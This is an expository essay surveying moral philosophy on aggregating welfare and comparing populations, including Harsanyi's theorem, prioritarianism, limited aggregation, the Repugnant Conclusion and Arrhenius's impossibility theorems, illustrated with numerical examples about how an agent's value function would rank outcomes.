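Even if Greaves is right about the word, an agent still needs a scale on which to compare lives, and a curve for that scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that, given Harsanyi's premises and impartiality, this curve also determines what is best for a single person facing a risk. If it is better for two people to have 5 units of welfare each than for one to have 10 and the other 0, then 5 units for certain is better for one person than an even chance of 10 or 0. Harsanyi's defenders can therefore support utilitarianism by arguing for Bernoulli's hypothesis, the claim that a prospect's value for a person is its expected welfare.

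Broome's example of the hours of philosophy makes the hypothesis seem implausible at first, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest some indirect support for it. Harsanyi's premises and impartiality together imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everyone, and neutrality may seem the least arbitrary one to impose. A prioritarian could reply that symmetry alone doesn't make a rule more likely to be true.

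### Giving people a fair chance

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise, that overall goodness satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate his objection with two patients who need the same donated kidney, would benefit equally from it and have waited equally long. Many people think that tossing a coin is better than simply giving the kidney to one of them. But if the kidney is worth 1 to either patient, total utility is 1 whoever gets it, so both options have the same expected total. An agent that maximises V with equal weights is indifferent between them, whatever the shape of g.

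Harsanyi doubted that lotteries make things fairer, and added in 1975 that a "great lottery of (pre-)life" has already given every child an equal chance of being each individual. Ma and Safra agree with him that real chances and these imaginary ones should count alike. They prove that an impartial observer who treats the two kinds of chance alike, respects each person's own preferences and never thinks it worse to randomise between equally good policies must be a utilitarian. Anyone who thinks the coin toss strictly better must therefore give real chances a value that imaginary ones lack. That seems natural in the case of the second patient, who gains nothing from a lottery held before she was born.

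Broome replies that the description of the outcome should include the unfairness. If being passed over without a fair chance lowers the second patient's welfare by 0.1 units, the direct gift totals 0.9 and the coin toss totals 1, so the coin toss ranks higher, as Diamond wanted. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but point out that someone still has to say how to redescribe the outcomes, and whether this can be done without contradiction. For example, if the patient never finds out, subtracting 0.1 assumes a theory of welfare in which unfairness makes a life worse even when it is never felt.

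They prefer to revise the theory of what is good for individuals. A 50% chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney. If a kidney is worth 1 and the chance is worth 0.6 to each of two patients, tossing a coin is worth 1.2 in total, while giving the kidney directly to one patient is worth only 1. In their analysis, the best-known alternatives to expected utility theory can produce this result only with rather ad hoc assumptions, while a theory on which people care about the chances themselves does better.

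### Priority and equality

Suppose a prioritarian agent can raise Ann's welfare from 64 to 74 or Bob's from 4 to 9. Helping Ann gives the larger unweighted sum, since she would gain 10 units and Bob would gain 5. But if g is the square root function, Ann's gain counts for about 0.60 and Bob's for 1, so the agent helps Bob.

Prioritarians also have to decide how steeply the value of a benefit declines as the recipient becomes better off. Bradley and Stefánsson describe a measure called the equality equivalent, which is the level that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as a given unequal distribution. For one person at 100 and another at 10, the equality equivalent is 55 on the unweighted sum, 43.3 if g is a square root and 31.6 if g is a logarithm. Two prioritarians could know everything about both people and still disagree about whether to exchange this distribution for one with both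 people at 40.

A concave g can conflict with ex ante Pareto. Suppose Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, and an agent must choose between giving Ann and Bob 4 units of welfare each for certain and tossing one coin that gives them both 10 or both 0. The toss is better for each of them, since its expected welfare is 5. But an agent that adds up the square roots of their welfare chooses the certain option, because its value is 4 and the expected value of the toss is 3.16. Prioritarians can deny Bernoulli's hypothesis and say that the certain option is better for each person. Or they can accept ex ante Pareto only for outcomes that are certain, on the ground that what matters morally is how people end up.

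Egalitarians care about how people's lives compare, so for them the value of helping Bob also depends on how Ann is doing. A simple egalitarian rule subtracts half the gap in their welfare from the total. If both have 10, the outcome is worth 20, and if one has 10 and the other 0, it is worth 5. A coin toss that gives both people 10 or both 0 therefore has an expected value of 10, while a toss that decides which of them gets 10 and which gets 0 has an expected value of 5. The rule values the two tosses differently even though each person's chances are the same in both, which conflicts with the first step of Harsanyi's proof. Greaves counts this as a principled reason for egalitarians to reject ex ante Pareto.

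The usual objection to egalitarianism is that it implies levelling down is good in one respect. If Ann has 64 and Bob has 4, reducing Ann to 4 removes the gap. Under the simple rule, this lowers the overall value from 38 to 8, but the removal of the gap still counts in its favour. Critics ask how anything can have improved when nobody is better off. Egalitarians can reply that unfairness is bad in itself, even when the only way to end it does more harm than good. Prioritarians avoid the dispute because they see nothing good in Ann's loss.

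### Many small harms against one grave harm

The sum, with or without weights, lets enough small harms outweigh any large one. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a counterexample in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. His rescuers can free him now only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching. An agent that adds up welfare would leave him there until the match ended if the audience were large enough.

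In *Should the numbers count?*, John Taurek (1977) denied that the number of people affected counts at all. He observed that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine. He also argued that if a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, and everyone else ought to do whatever he ought to do, then no one is obliged to save the life instead.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, asked whether the man's position might differ from everyone else's. One obvious difference is that the arm is his, and morality may let people favour themselves without letting bystanders favour them too. Parfit's main reply was that giving each person equal weight means saving the larger number: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." *Outline of a taxonomy of approaches to aggregation* endorses this reply and concludes that no serious moral theory can forbid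 aggregation altogether.

Parfit's reply works well against Taurek, but it does not settle Scanlon's case, where the people on the two sides have very different amounts at stake. Limited aggregation treats the cases differently. Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) starts from the common judgements that one should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but save one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* explains Voorhoeve's principle. Each person with something at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with. The principle is to satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims.

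In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017), Voorhoeve explains when a claim is relevant by asking whether one could sympathise with a person who wanted to put her own claim first. One might sympathise with someone who would rather keep the use of her legs than save a stranger's life, but hardly with someone who would rather avoid a headache than save that life.

In the opening case, a loss of 0.001 is one hundred-thousandth of the competing loss, so it is irrelevant on any plausible threshold, and N makes no difference. But the threshold is a further value parameter. If a claim must be at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor to count, 11 people who would each lose 10 units outweigh one who would lose 100, whereas no number of them would if the threshold were a fifth.

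### Whether the small harms can be kept from adding up

Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that some number of headaches is worse than a death. A broken ankle is worse than a mild sprain, but enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and enough mild headaches are worse than one sprain. His conclusion follows if similar steps lead all the way up to death and if "better than" is transitive.

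A numerical example shows the difficulty for limited aggregation. Suppose the threshold is a tenth and an agent can prevent the harm in one row of this table but not in another.

| People harmed | Loss to each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 11 | 10 | 110 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 |
| 1,300 | 0.1 | 130 |
| 14,000 | 0.01 | 140 |
| 150,000 | 0.001 | 150 |

In a choice between any two neighbouring rows, the smaller losses are relevant and add up to more, so the agent prevents the harm in the lower row. In a choice between the first row and the last, the smaller losses are irrelevant, so it prevents the harm in the first row. These choices form a circle, like the preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago, so no utility function can represent them. If limited aggregation is correct, an agent that ranks outcomes by V will get some cases wrong, whatever its w and g.

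Norcross considers two ways out. The first is to break the sequence, perhaps by holding that death is worse than any number of lesser misfortunes. He asks whether anyone can seriously believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. The second is to deny that "better than" is transitive. He describes a trolley driver who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion mild headaches. If each option is better than one alternative and worse than the other, the driver has no permissible choice.

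He also points out that people accept a few extra deaths for the convenience of a higher speed limit. *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) makes a similar argument about risk. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would be expected to die. Most people would run such a risk to get rid of a day-long headache, so it seems to follow that one death is better than five million of these headaches. A critic could reject the last step, because a person who takes a tiny risk for her own benefit is not imposing a certain death on somebody else.

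Defenders of limited aggregation can also say that their view is about what one ought to do, not about which outcome is better. They could grant that 150,000 tiny losses are worse in total than one large loss, but deny that anyone may ignore the large loss to prevent the tiny ones. V could then rank the outcomes correctly, and the agent would still act wrongly by always choosing the option with the highest V. But this reply leaves the circle of choices in place. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to solve the problems the circle causes fails.

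Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) posed a dilemma for every version of limited aggregation. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* restates it with a hospital that can help only one of two wards. Ward A has one dying patient, and Ward B has a thousand people who will each lose a finger. Losing a finger is too minor to count against a death, so the hospital helps Ward A. Then a hundred people facing paraplegia arrive in Ward A, and five facing the loss of a limb arrive in Ward B. On some versions of limited aggregation, the five limbs outweigh the life and the thousand fingers outweigh the hundred cases of paraplegia, so the hospital should switch to Ward B, even though Ward A received more new patients with worse injuries. Hart agrees that this is absurd and rejects those versions.

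The remaining versions face the other side of the dilemma. Taken separately, five limbs outweigh one life, and a thousand fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia. But if the hospital merges the two winning groups into one ward and the two losing groups into another, it should now help the losers. Hart shows that every form of limited aggregation allows such reversals, but he doesn't think they refute it. The presence of a dying patient changes whether fingers count, just as a football player's value to a team depends on who else is in it, so we shouldn't expect the results of the separate comparisons to hold once the groups are merged.

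Under this defence, it matters which claims belong to the same decision. A hospital director who decides about all the patients at once may help different people from one who decides about two pairs of groups in turn, and no medical fact about the patients determines how to divide the decisions. Horton later argued that limited aggregation goes wrong when an agent faces risk and a series of choices. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu shows that the same problem arises without risk, and argues that the fault lies in the principles Horton used to link choices made at different times.

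Tomlin argues that the view breaks plausible rules of consistency, and Mann defends it against him in *The relevance view*. Mann (2026), summarising a thesis on the subject, still presents the view as a coherent middle position between adding everything up and adding nothing. If the view is right, it also affects duties to people in the distant future, since *Longtermism and aggregation* argues that each of them has only an extremely weak claim on attempts to help them.

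### What a complete survey would leave open

Suppose researchers could measure everyone's welfare perfectly. In the opening case, they find that the one individual would fall from 100 to 0, that N is 150,000, and that each of the others would lose exactly 0.001. An agent with these measurements would still need a rule for weighing the one large loss against the many small ones.

| Rule | Number of others at which the agent switches to protecting them |
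|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | 100,000 |
| Weight of 0.1 on each of the others | 1,000,000 |
| g = square root, others start at 100 | About 200,000 |
| g = square root, others start at 1 | About 20,000 |
| Limited aggregation | Never |

The survey can show whether the others start at a level of 100 or 1, which a prioritarian needs to know, but it cannot show whether the agent should be a prioritarian. With 150,000 others at a level of 100, an agent that uses the unweighted sum would protect them, while an agent that uses the square root, the weight of 0.1 or limited aggregation would protect the one.

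Health economists sometimes use surveys to measure how good a state of health is, asking how many people in one condition it would take to match one person in another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this "person trade-off" method assumes that moral value is the sum of welfare. Results that seem to support adding up welfare are therefore not independent evidence for it.

Psychological facts could matter indirectly. Many people's confidence in limited aggregation comes from intuitions about enormous numbers, and Wu considers the possibility that people systematically neglect how small things add up to something big when they form these intuitions. If they do, the intuitions are poor evidence for limited aggregation. But such a finding would matter only to someone who uses intuitions to decide which rule is right.

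### Weights between kinds of being

An agent comparing a fish with a human multiplies its factual estimate of the fish's loss by the moral weight it gives fish, so agents with very different views can make the same choices. In this table, an injury to a human is a loss of 1 unit, and three agents all assign a weighted loss of 0.01 to the same injury in a fish.

| Estimated loss to the fish | Weight w on fish | Weighted loss now | Weighted loss if fish turn out to suffer as much as humans |
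|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Nobody could tell these agents apart by watching how they treat fish today. Their choices would diverge only after the discovery, which the third agent had already allowed for. Designers who chose 0.01 because it led to acceptable decisions might not know which of the three they had built.

The loss is hard to estimate because the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem have no common unit. We can set a fish's worst life at 0 and its best at 1, and do the same for a human, but this doesn't show whether the two ranges are equally large. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss several other ways to measure welfare. One counts the smallest changes in pleasure that a creature can notice. If a human can distinguish 100 levels of pain and a fish only 10, the fish's worst pain would be a tenth as bad as the human's,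 but this assumes that each noticeable step is equally large for both. Another uses a physical quantity, such as the rate at which neurons fire, and assumes that the same physical change can't matter more to one creature than to another. Bradley and Stefánsson see no difficulty in principle in comparing individuals, since the comparisons depend on measurable features of the individuals and their circumstances. But someone still has to decide which features to measure and how they relate to welfare.

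Anyone who extends the principle of impartiality to all creatures that have welfare will set w to 1 for fish. On this view, the world would be neither better nor worse if a fish and a human swapped levels of welfare. Someone who thinks moral status comes in degrees will limit the principle to humans, or to beings with certain mental abilities, and can accept a lower weight for fish, even if the two people agree completely about what fish feel.

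The shape of g also matters. Suppose a fish has a lifetime welfare of 1 and a human has 81, and g is a square root. Raising the fish's welfare to 2 increases g by 0.41, while raising the human's to 82 increases it by 0.055. With equal weights, the extra unit of welfare therefore counts about 7.5 times as much for the fish as for the human. A prioritarian who finds this hard to believe could lower w for fish, or could measure how badly off a creature is against a good life for its own kind, but either change is a moral choice.

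Limited aggregation also raises the problem of how to measure the strength of a claim. A commenter on *Partial Aggregation's Utility Monster*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether people's interest in eating animal products might outweigh an animal's interest in not being born into a factory farm, simply because people live so much longer. The commenter finds the idea dubious, but it could work as follows. If a person gains 0.01 units a day from eating chicken for 80 years, she gains about 292 units. A chicken that loses 1 unit a day for six weeks loses 42. If a claim must be at least a fifth as strong as the competing claim to be relevant, the chicken's claim is irrelevant, however many chickens share its position. Compared day by day, the chicken's claim is a hundred times as strong as the person's, so the person's claim is irrelevant instead.

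## Comparing populations of different size

Many decisions change how many individuals will exist as well as how well they will live. If people stopped eating chicken, farmers would stop breeding chickens for meat, and the birds they would have bred would never exist. An agent needs a population axiology to judge such decisions, that is, a theory that ranks outcomes in which different numbers of individuals exist. The critical level c in the formula for V supplies one, but several well-known population axiologies don't fit the formula.

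Suppose an agent can use a fixed stock of resources to bring about one of two futures. In future A, 10 billion people each have a welfare of 100. In future Z, 10 trillion people each have a welfare of 1, barely above the level of a neutral life. The table gives the value of each future on four views, where n is the number of people and ū is their average welfare.

| View | Formula | Future A | Future Z |
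|---|---|---|---|
| Total | n · ū | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Average | ū | 100 | 1 |
| Critical level, with c = 2 | n · (ū − c) | 9.8 × 10^11 | −10^13 |
| Variable value, with K = 10^10 | ū · nK / (n + K) | 5 × 10^11 | About 10^10 |

Z has ten times the value of A on the total view, but A has a hundred times the value of Z on the average view. On the critical-level view, Z is worse than an empty world, which has a value of 0. Agents with these views can agree about every life in both futures and still rank the futures differently. The table leaves out person-affecting views because they compare outcomes person by person and don't give each outcome its own value.

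### The total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, each life adds its own welfare to the value of the world, whoever else exists. An agent can therefore ignore everyone its choice doesn't affect, a property philosophers call separability. For example, a couple deciding whether to have a child don't need to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were, although on the average view they should. Separability is one of the main attractions of the total view.

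The usual objection is that Z is not better than A. Parfit generalized the point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the total view, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members' lives were barely worth living. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Henry Sidgwick had already seen in 1874 that utilitarianism has this implication, as Arrhenius notes in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*. In one of Parfit's versions, the people in Z do not suffer, but they have little to enjoy except muzak and potatoes.

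Giving priority to the worse off strengthens the preference for Z. If g is a square root and c is 0, each life in A counts for 10 and each life in Z for 1, so Z's total is a hundred times A's.

The total view also has an implication that many people find harder to accept, which Arrhenius (2011) calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*. Suppose 10 billion people have a welfare of −100 and 3 trillion others have a welfare of 1. The total is 2 × 10^12, twice the total in A, so the total view ranks this world above A, where everybody flourishes.

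### The average view

The average view avoids both conclusions, because adding people with low welfare to a flourishing population lowers the average. It also fits the idea that a world is better when people typically live better lives, and that having more people does not in itself improve it.

However, the average view can disregard the number of people in ways that are hard to defend. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* gives the example of an agent who can either raise 10 billion people from a welfare of 1 to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. On the average view, the first option is better even if the second would create trillions of good lives. A critic of the total view might accept that, but the average view's ranking of bad worlds is harder to accept. If the only person alive has a welfare of −100, adding a second person at −50 raises the average to −75, so the average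 view counts the creation of another miserable life as an improvement.

### Critical levels and the Sadistic Conclusion

A critical-level view keeps separability and can still rank A above Z. Each life adds its welfare minus a critical level c, so with c = 2 every life in Z makes the world worse. The ranking reverses at c of about 0.9, and nothing about the two futures indicates whether c should be higher or lower than that.

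A positive critical level doesn't remove the trade-off between quality and numbers, because enough lives slightly above c can still outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones. With c = 2, 10 trillion lives at 2.1 have a total value of 10^12, slightly more than A's. A defender can set c high enough that any life above it seems clearly good, but then many decent lives fall below it, and adding them counts as bad.

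*An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius, 1999) shows that this view can favour adding a person whose life is bad over adding people whose lives are worth living, which Arrhenius calls a Sadistic Conclusion. If c is 10, adding ten people with a welfare of 5 each changes the value of the world by 10 × (5 − 10) = −50, while adding one person with a welfare of −10 changes it by only −10 − 10 = −20. The average view has the same problem. If ten people each have a welfare of 100, adding ten more at 1 lowers the average to 50.5, while adding one person at −10 lowers it only to 90.

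A stronger version compares whole worlds. With c = 2, a world of 10 billion people at −100 has a value of about −10^12, and Z has a value of −10^13. The critical-level view therefore ranks Z, where every life is worth living, below a world where everyone is miserable. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, every view that adds up a value for each life in this way implies the Repugnant Conclusion if c is zero or negative, and implies that some world of good lives is worse than a world of terrible ones if c is positive.

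### Variable-value views

Variable-value views, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983, are meant to combine the advantages of totals and averages. They multiply average welfare by a number that grows with the population n but never exceeds a limit K. In the table this multiplier is nK / (n + K), which is close to n when n is much smaller than K, and close to K when n is much larger. An extra life therefore adds nearly its full welfare to the value of a small population, but affects the value of a large one mainly by changing the average.

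This seems a reasonable compromise to anyone who thinks the survival of the last thousand people matters more than adding a thousand to a population of billions. But its ranking of A and Z depends on K. The view favours A by about fifty to one when K = 10^10 and Z by about five to one when K = 10^13, and the ranking switches when K is about 1.1 × 10^12. In populations far above K, the view behaves like the average view, so it has sadistic implications too.

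### Person-affecting views

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. A simple version compares outcomes X and Y by summing u_i(X) − u_i(Y) over the people who exist in both. This view explains why a couple wrongs nobody by deciding not to have a child who would have been happy, since no one misses out.

If nobody would live in both A and Z, the simple version has nothing to add up, so it ranks neither above the other. Parfit argued that most choices with lasting effects also change who will be born, which would limit the version's use. It also gives no reason against creating someone with a welfare of −100, because that person would exist in only one of the outcomes. Many defenders therefore add that miserable lives count against an outcome, although happy lives don't count for it.

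Even happy lives raise a difficulty for person-affecting views. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a welfare of 1, or the same child with a welfare of 5. If adding a happy child makes the world neither better nor worse, having no child is exactly as good as having the child at either level. But the child is better off at 5 than at 1. A person-affecting theorist must therefore deny that these outcomes can all be ranked on one scale, so no utility function can represent the view.

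### Four conditions that cannot all be true

Every view so far has an implication that many people reject, which might only mean that nobody has yet found the right formula. Arrhenius proved a series of theorems to show that the difficulty goes deeper. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives shorter proofs of them and corrects a mistake in one. The following theorem uses four conditions:

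- **Quality.** At least one population in which everyone is equally and very well off is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance Addition.** An outcome does not become worse if everyone already in it gains and extra people with positive welfare are added.
- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any number of people at a high level of welfare, and choose a low level and one in between. For some number of people at the low level, it would be at least as good for both groups to be at the level in between.
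- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the other, then the equal population is better.

Suppose that future A is a population of the kind that Quality describes, and that any welfare up to 3 counts as very low. Each row of the table is at least as good as the one above it.

| Outcome | Welfare | Condition |
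|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | Starting point |
| A+ | The same people at 101, and 990 billion others at 1 | Dominance Addition |
| B | All 1 trillion people at 2 | Inequality Aversion |
| B+ | All 1 trillion people at 3 | Egalitarian Dominance |
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | Quality |

Egalitarian Dominance implies that B+ is better than B. If "at least as good as" is transitive, B+ is also better than A. But under Quality, A is at least as good as B+, so the four conditions contradict each other.

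The figure of 990 billion is an illustration that makes total welfare equal in A+ and B. Someone who cares more about the losses of the best off can demand a larger number, and Dominance Addition allows any number of extra people. As Arrhenius points out, Inequality Aversion even permits a theory on which a hundred people must rise from 0 to 10 to make up for one person falling from 20 to 10. The condition excludes only theories that give the best off absolute priority.

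The total view avoids the contradiction by violating Quality. The average view violates Dominance Addition, because the average falls from 100 in A to 2 in A+. Variable-value views also violate it, as does a critical-level view with c = 5, on which each added person makes the world worse by 4. A rule that ranks outcomes only by their best-off member violates Inequality Aversion, and a rule that ranks all populations as equal violates Egalitarian Dominance.

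The simple person-affecting view ranks A, A+ and B+ in a cycle. It ranks A+ above A because the original 10 billion people are better off in A+. A+, B and B+ contain the same people, so the view compares them by total welfare and ranks B+ highest. But it ranks A above B+ when comparing the two directly, because it then counts only the original people, who are much better off in A.

An agent that ranks outcomes by V gives each outcome one number, so its ranking cannot be circular. It must therefore violate at least one of the four conditions, and better information about A, A+, B or B+ would not change which ones it violates.

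### Doing without Dominance Addition

Critics reject Dominance Addition more often than any other condition. Everyone in A is equally well off, while almost everyone in A+ is far worse off than a fortunate minority. An egalitarian might well think that this inequality outweighs the minority's small gain and the addition of people whose lives are barely worth living.

Another of Arrhenius's theorems shows that rejecting it isn't enough. The theorem assumes Non-Sadism, the condition that adding people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding people with negative welfare. It also assumes that if enough people rise from very low to very high welfare, their gains can make up for one person falling from slightly above neutral to slightly below.

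In Thomas's version, some people at 100 join a background population at 3. Suppose we lower one of the background people to −1 and raise the others to 100. The result is at least as good if enough people are raised. Replacing the person at −1 with any number of people at 1 is also at least as good, by Non-Sadism. If there are enough people at 1, it is at least as good for everyone to be at 2, by Inequality Aversion, and better still for everyone to be at 3. So adding a larger number of people at 3 to the background population is better than adding the people at 100.

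Anyone who rejects Dominance Addition to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion must accept this related conclusion or reject another condition. Average and critical-level views violate Non-Sadism.

### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) treats the theorem as a proof that the Repugnant Conclusion is true. It starts with a million people at welfare level 100, raises them to 101 while adding 99 million people at 1, and then puts everyone at 3. Huemer defends the first move by arguing that an outcome is better if everyone who would exist in either outcome would prefer it out of self-interest. The original people each gain a unit, and the added people would rather have a life worth living than none. If the added people's interests don't count, the original people's gains still favour the move. The second move raises both total and average welfare and removes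 the inequality, so he thinks only someone who finds equality bad in itself could object.

An egalitarian can answer the first argument, since she thinks inequality can make a world worse even when that world is better for everybody. Huemer therefore also tries to explain why the Repugnant Conclusion seems false. People who compare A and Z tend to imagine living in each and prefer to live in A, but this ignores how many people get to live. People are also bad at imagining large numbers, so ten trillion lives may not feel much different from ten billion. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) adds that people may picture a life barely worth living as a bad one.

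These biases weaken one reason for rejecting the conclusion, but they have less force against a critic who objects to what Z lacks. If its inhabitants have no art, science or close friendships, she may think that no quantity of small pleasures makes up for the absence of these goods, and she can think so without misjudging any number.

In a joint statement, Zuber and 28 colleagues agree that a population axiology is not inadequate merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that other properties of a theory may prove decisive. They disagree about why. Some regard the impossibility theorems as strong arguments for the conclusion, while others note that a theory can imply it without recommending anything repugnant in practice, since vast populations may never be possible. The statement is good evidence that specialists no longer treat the Repugnant Conclusion as refuting any theory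 that implies it, but it leaves open whether the conclusion is true. Late in life, Parfit came to think that he had been wrong to dismiss strong arguments just because they led to implausible conclusions.

### Giving up transitivity or completeness

A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, deny that "better than" is transitive. They can then accept every step from A to B+ and still hold that A is better than B+. Huemer argues against them with four unrelated goods, P, Q, R and S. Suppose P is better than Q, Q than R, R than S, and S than P. Then P and R together should be better than Q and S together, since P is better than Q and R is better than S. But Q and S together should also be better than P and R together, since Q is better than R and S is better than P. Each pair would be better than the other. Someone who denies transitivity could reject the assumption that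 the goods combine so simply, though it is hard to see why unrelated goods wouldn't.

Parfit preferred to give up completeness, the assumption that of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equally good. For example, a career as a writer might be no better for someone than a career as a doctor, which might be no better than a slightly less successful writing career. Yet the first writing career is better than the second. In Parfit's terms, the medical career and either writing career are imprecisely equally good. He suggested that two populations can also be imprecisely equally good when one is better in equality and total welfare and the other is better in the quality of the best things in life.

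In one of Parfit's examples, the best off fall from a welfare of 101 to 99, and everyone else rises from 95 to 99. He proposed that the equal outcome is only imprecisely as good as the unequal one. Since this relation isn't transitive, a long series of such moves could end in an outcome clearly worse than A. He admitted that the claim seems implausible for such a small loss, but found it easier to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion.

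Arrhenius doubts that the values conflict here. The best things in life may get worse for people who fall from 101 to 99, but better for those who rise from 95. He also describes a life of sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering. This life is barely worth living but contains the best things in life, so a population of people with such lives need not lose those things. If imprecision can't show that this population is worse than A, it can't show that a muzak and potatoes population is worse than A either. People with muzak and potatoes could have slightly higher welfare than people with the splendid years and the suffering, and their population would then be better than that one by Egalitarian Dominance.

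Leaving some populations unranked doesn't remove the contradiction either, unless it affects the conditions themselves. If A were at least as good as B+, it would be better than A+, which Dominance Addition denies. Parfit's solution works because it weakens Inequality Aversion. A fixed utility function can't adopt this solution because it gives A+ and B definite numbers. Designers would have to build an agent that leaves some outcomes unranked. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* proves that at least two comparisons in such a circle must remain uncertain.

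Another way to keep Quality is to hold that no number of poor lives can outweigh enough excellent ones. Baker discusses a similar view about bad lives, that some number of hellish lives is worse than any number of barely bad ones. In Thomas's framework, neighbouring levels of welfare differ by about as much as eating a gram of chocolate, and a finite number of these steps leads from an excellent life down to a poor one. If adding more lives could make up for the loss at every step, it could make up for the whole drop, which these views deny. So there must be a step at which a gram of chocolate for each person matters more than any number of additional lives. The sequence from mild headaches to death led to the same difficulty.

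### Whether the question was already answered

Knutsson (2024) rejects the idea that population ethics faces an unsolved paradox. He thinks Hermann Vetter, Clark Wolf, David Benatar and Christoph Fehige had published largely correct answers by the 1990s. Wolf's theory ranks outcomes by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to break ties. Fehige held that nothing can be better than an empty world. He compared a person's preferences to a barrel of water that is full when none of them is frustrated. One frustrated preference lowers the level slightly, but satisfying more preferences can't raise it above the rim.

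Knutsson himself holds that adding individuals never makes things better in itself, and that positive welfare does not exist. On this view, neither A nor Z can be better than an empty world. If the people in Z have many small frustrations and the people in A have few, Z is much worse than A.

He argues that Arrhenius's theorems do not trouble him, because most of them assume that benefits to people who are already well off can make up for someone else's misery. That reply doesn't apply to the theorem that uses the Quality and Dominance Addition conditions, which involves no miserable people. But if no life has positive welfare, both conditions describe lives that can't exist, so neither can be contradicted.

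Other philosophers object that his view implies that having children is generally wrong and that the best possible world is uninhabited. They also usually believe that a very good life with one brief headache is worth having. Knutsson accepts the first two implications as correct and attributes most of the disagreement to different starting judgements. This is fair, but it weakens his claim that the field has its answers, because he gives people who think happiness is more than relief from misery no reason to change their minds. An agent built on his view and one built on the total view would make opposite choices about almost any chance to create happy lives.

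### What a large background population changes

Facts about other individuals can still bring some of these views closer together in practice. The average view depends on everyone who exists, including those the agent can't affect. If b such people have an average welfare of c, adding n people with an average of ū changes the overall average by:

n · (ū − c) / (n + b)

When b is much larger than the number of people the agent could add, the denominator is almost the same for every option. The agent then does best by maximising n · (ū − c), which is the critical-level formula with the background average c as the critical level. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* proves this result for average views and variable-value views. If the background average is 0, both kinds of view come close to the total view.

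The paper also estimates how many individuals the background contains. About 10^11 humans have ever lived. At least 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs went extinct 66 million years ago, and if at least a tenth of them died each year, at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived and died. Weighting them by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces this to about 10^13 human equivalents. The next table adds A or Z to each of these backgrounds, assuming the background average is 0.

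| Background | Average after adding A | Average after adding Z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 10^11, humans only | 9.1 | 0.99 |
| 10^13, mammals with reduced weights | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 6.6 × 10^17, mammals with full weight | 1.5 × 10^−6 | 1.5 × 10^−5 |

The average view switches from A to Z when the background reaches about 1.1 × 10^12 people. The variable-value view switched at the same value of K, because nK / (n + K) has the same effect as K background people at 0. In the last row, the average view favours Z by almost exactly ten to one, as the total view does. The result depends on the weight w, since an agent that counts only humans would still choose A.

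The result depends just as much on how good the background lives are. If they averaged 2 and there were enough of them, adding Z would lower the overall average, so Z would be worse than nothing on the average view, as it is on the critical-level view. The paper suggests that the average for small wild animals is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly below it. If most of the background is alien civilisations, the average could be almost anything.

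The convergence also affects how much a present generation should give up to avoid a catastrophe. In the paper's example, 10 billion people are alive, each with a welfare of 1. Another 10^17 people, each with a welfare of 2, will live later unless a catastrophe with a probability of one half occurs. On the average view with no background lives, reducing that probability by one in a billion is worth a loss of about 2 × 10^−9 units of welfare to each person alive. The figure rises to about 4 × 10^−6 with 10^13 background lives at welfare 0, and to about 0.02 with 10^20, the same as on the total view.

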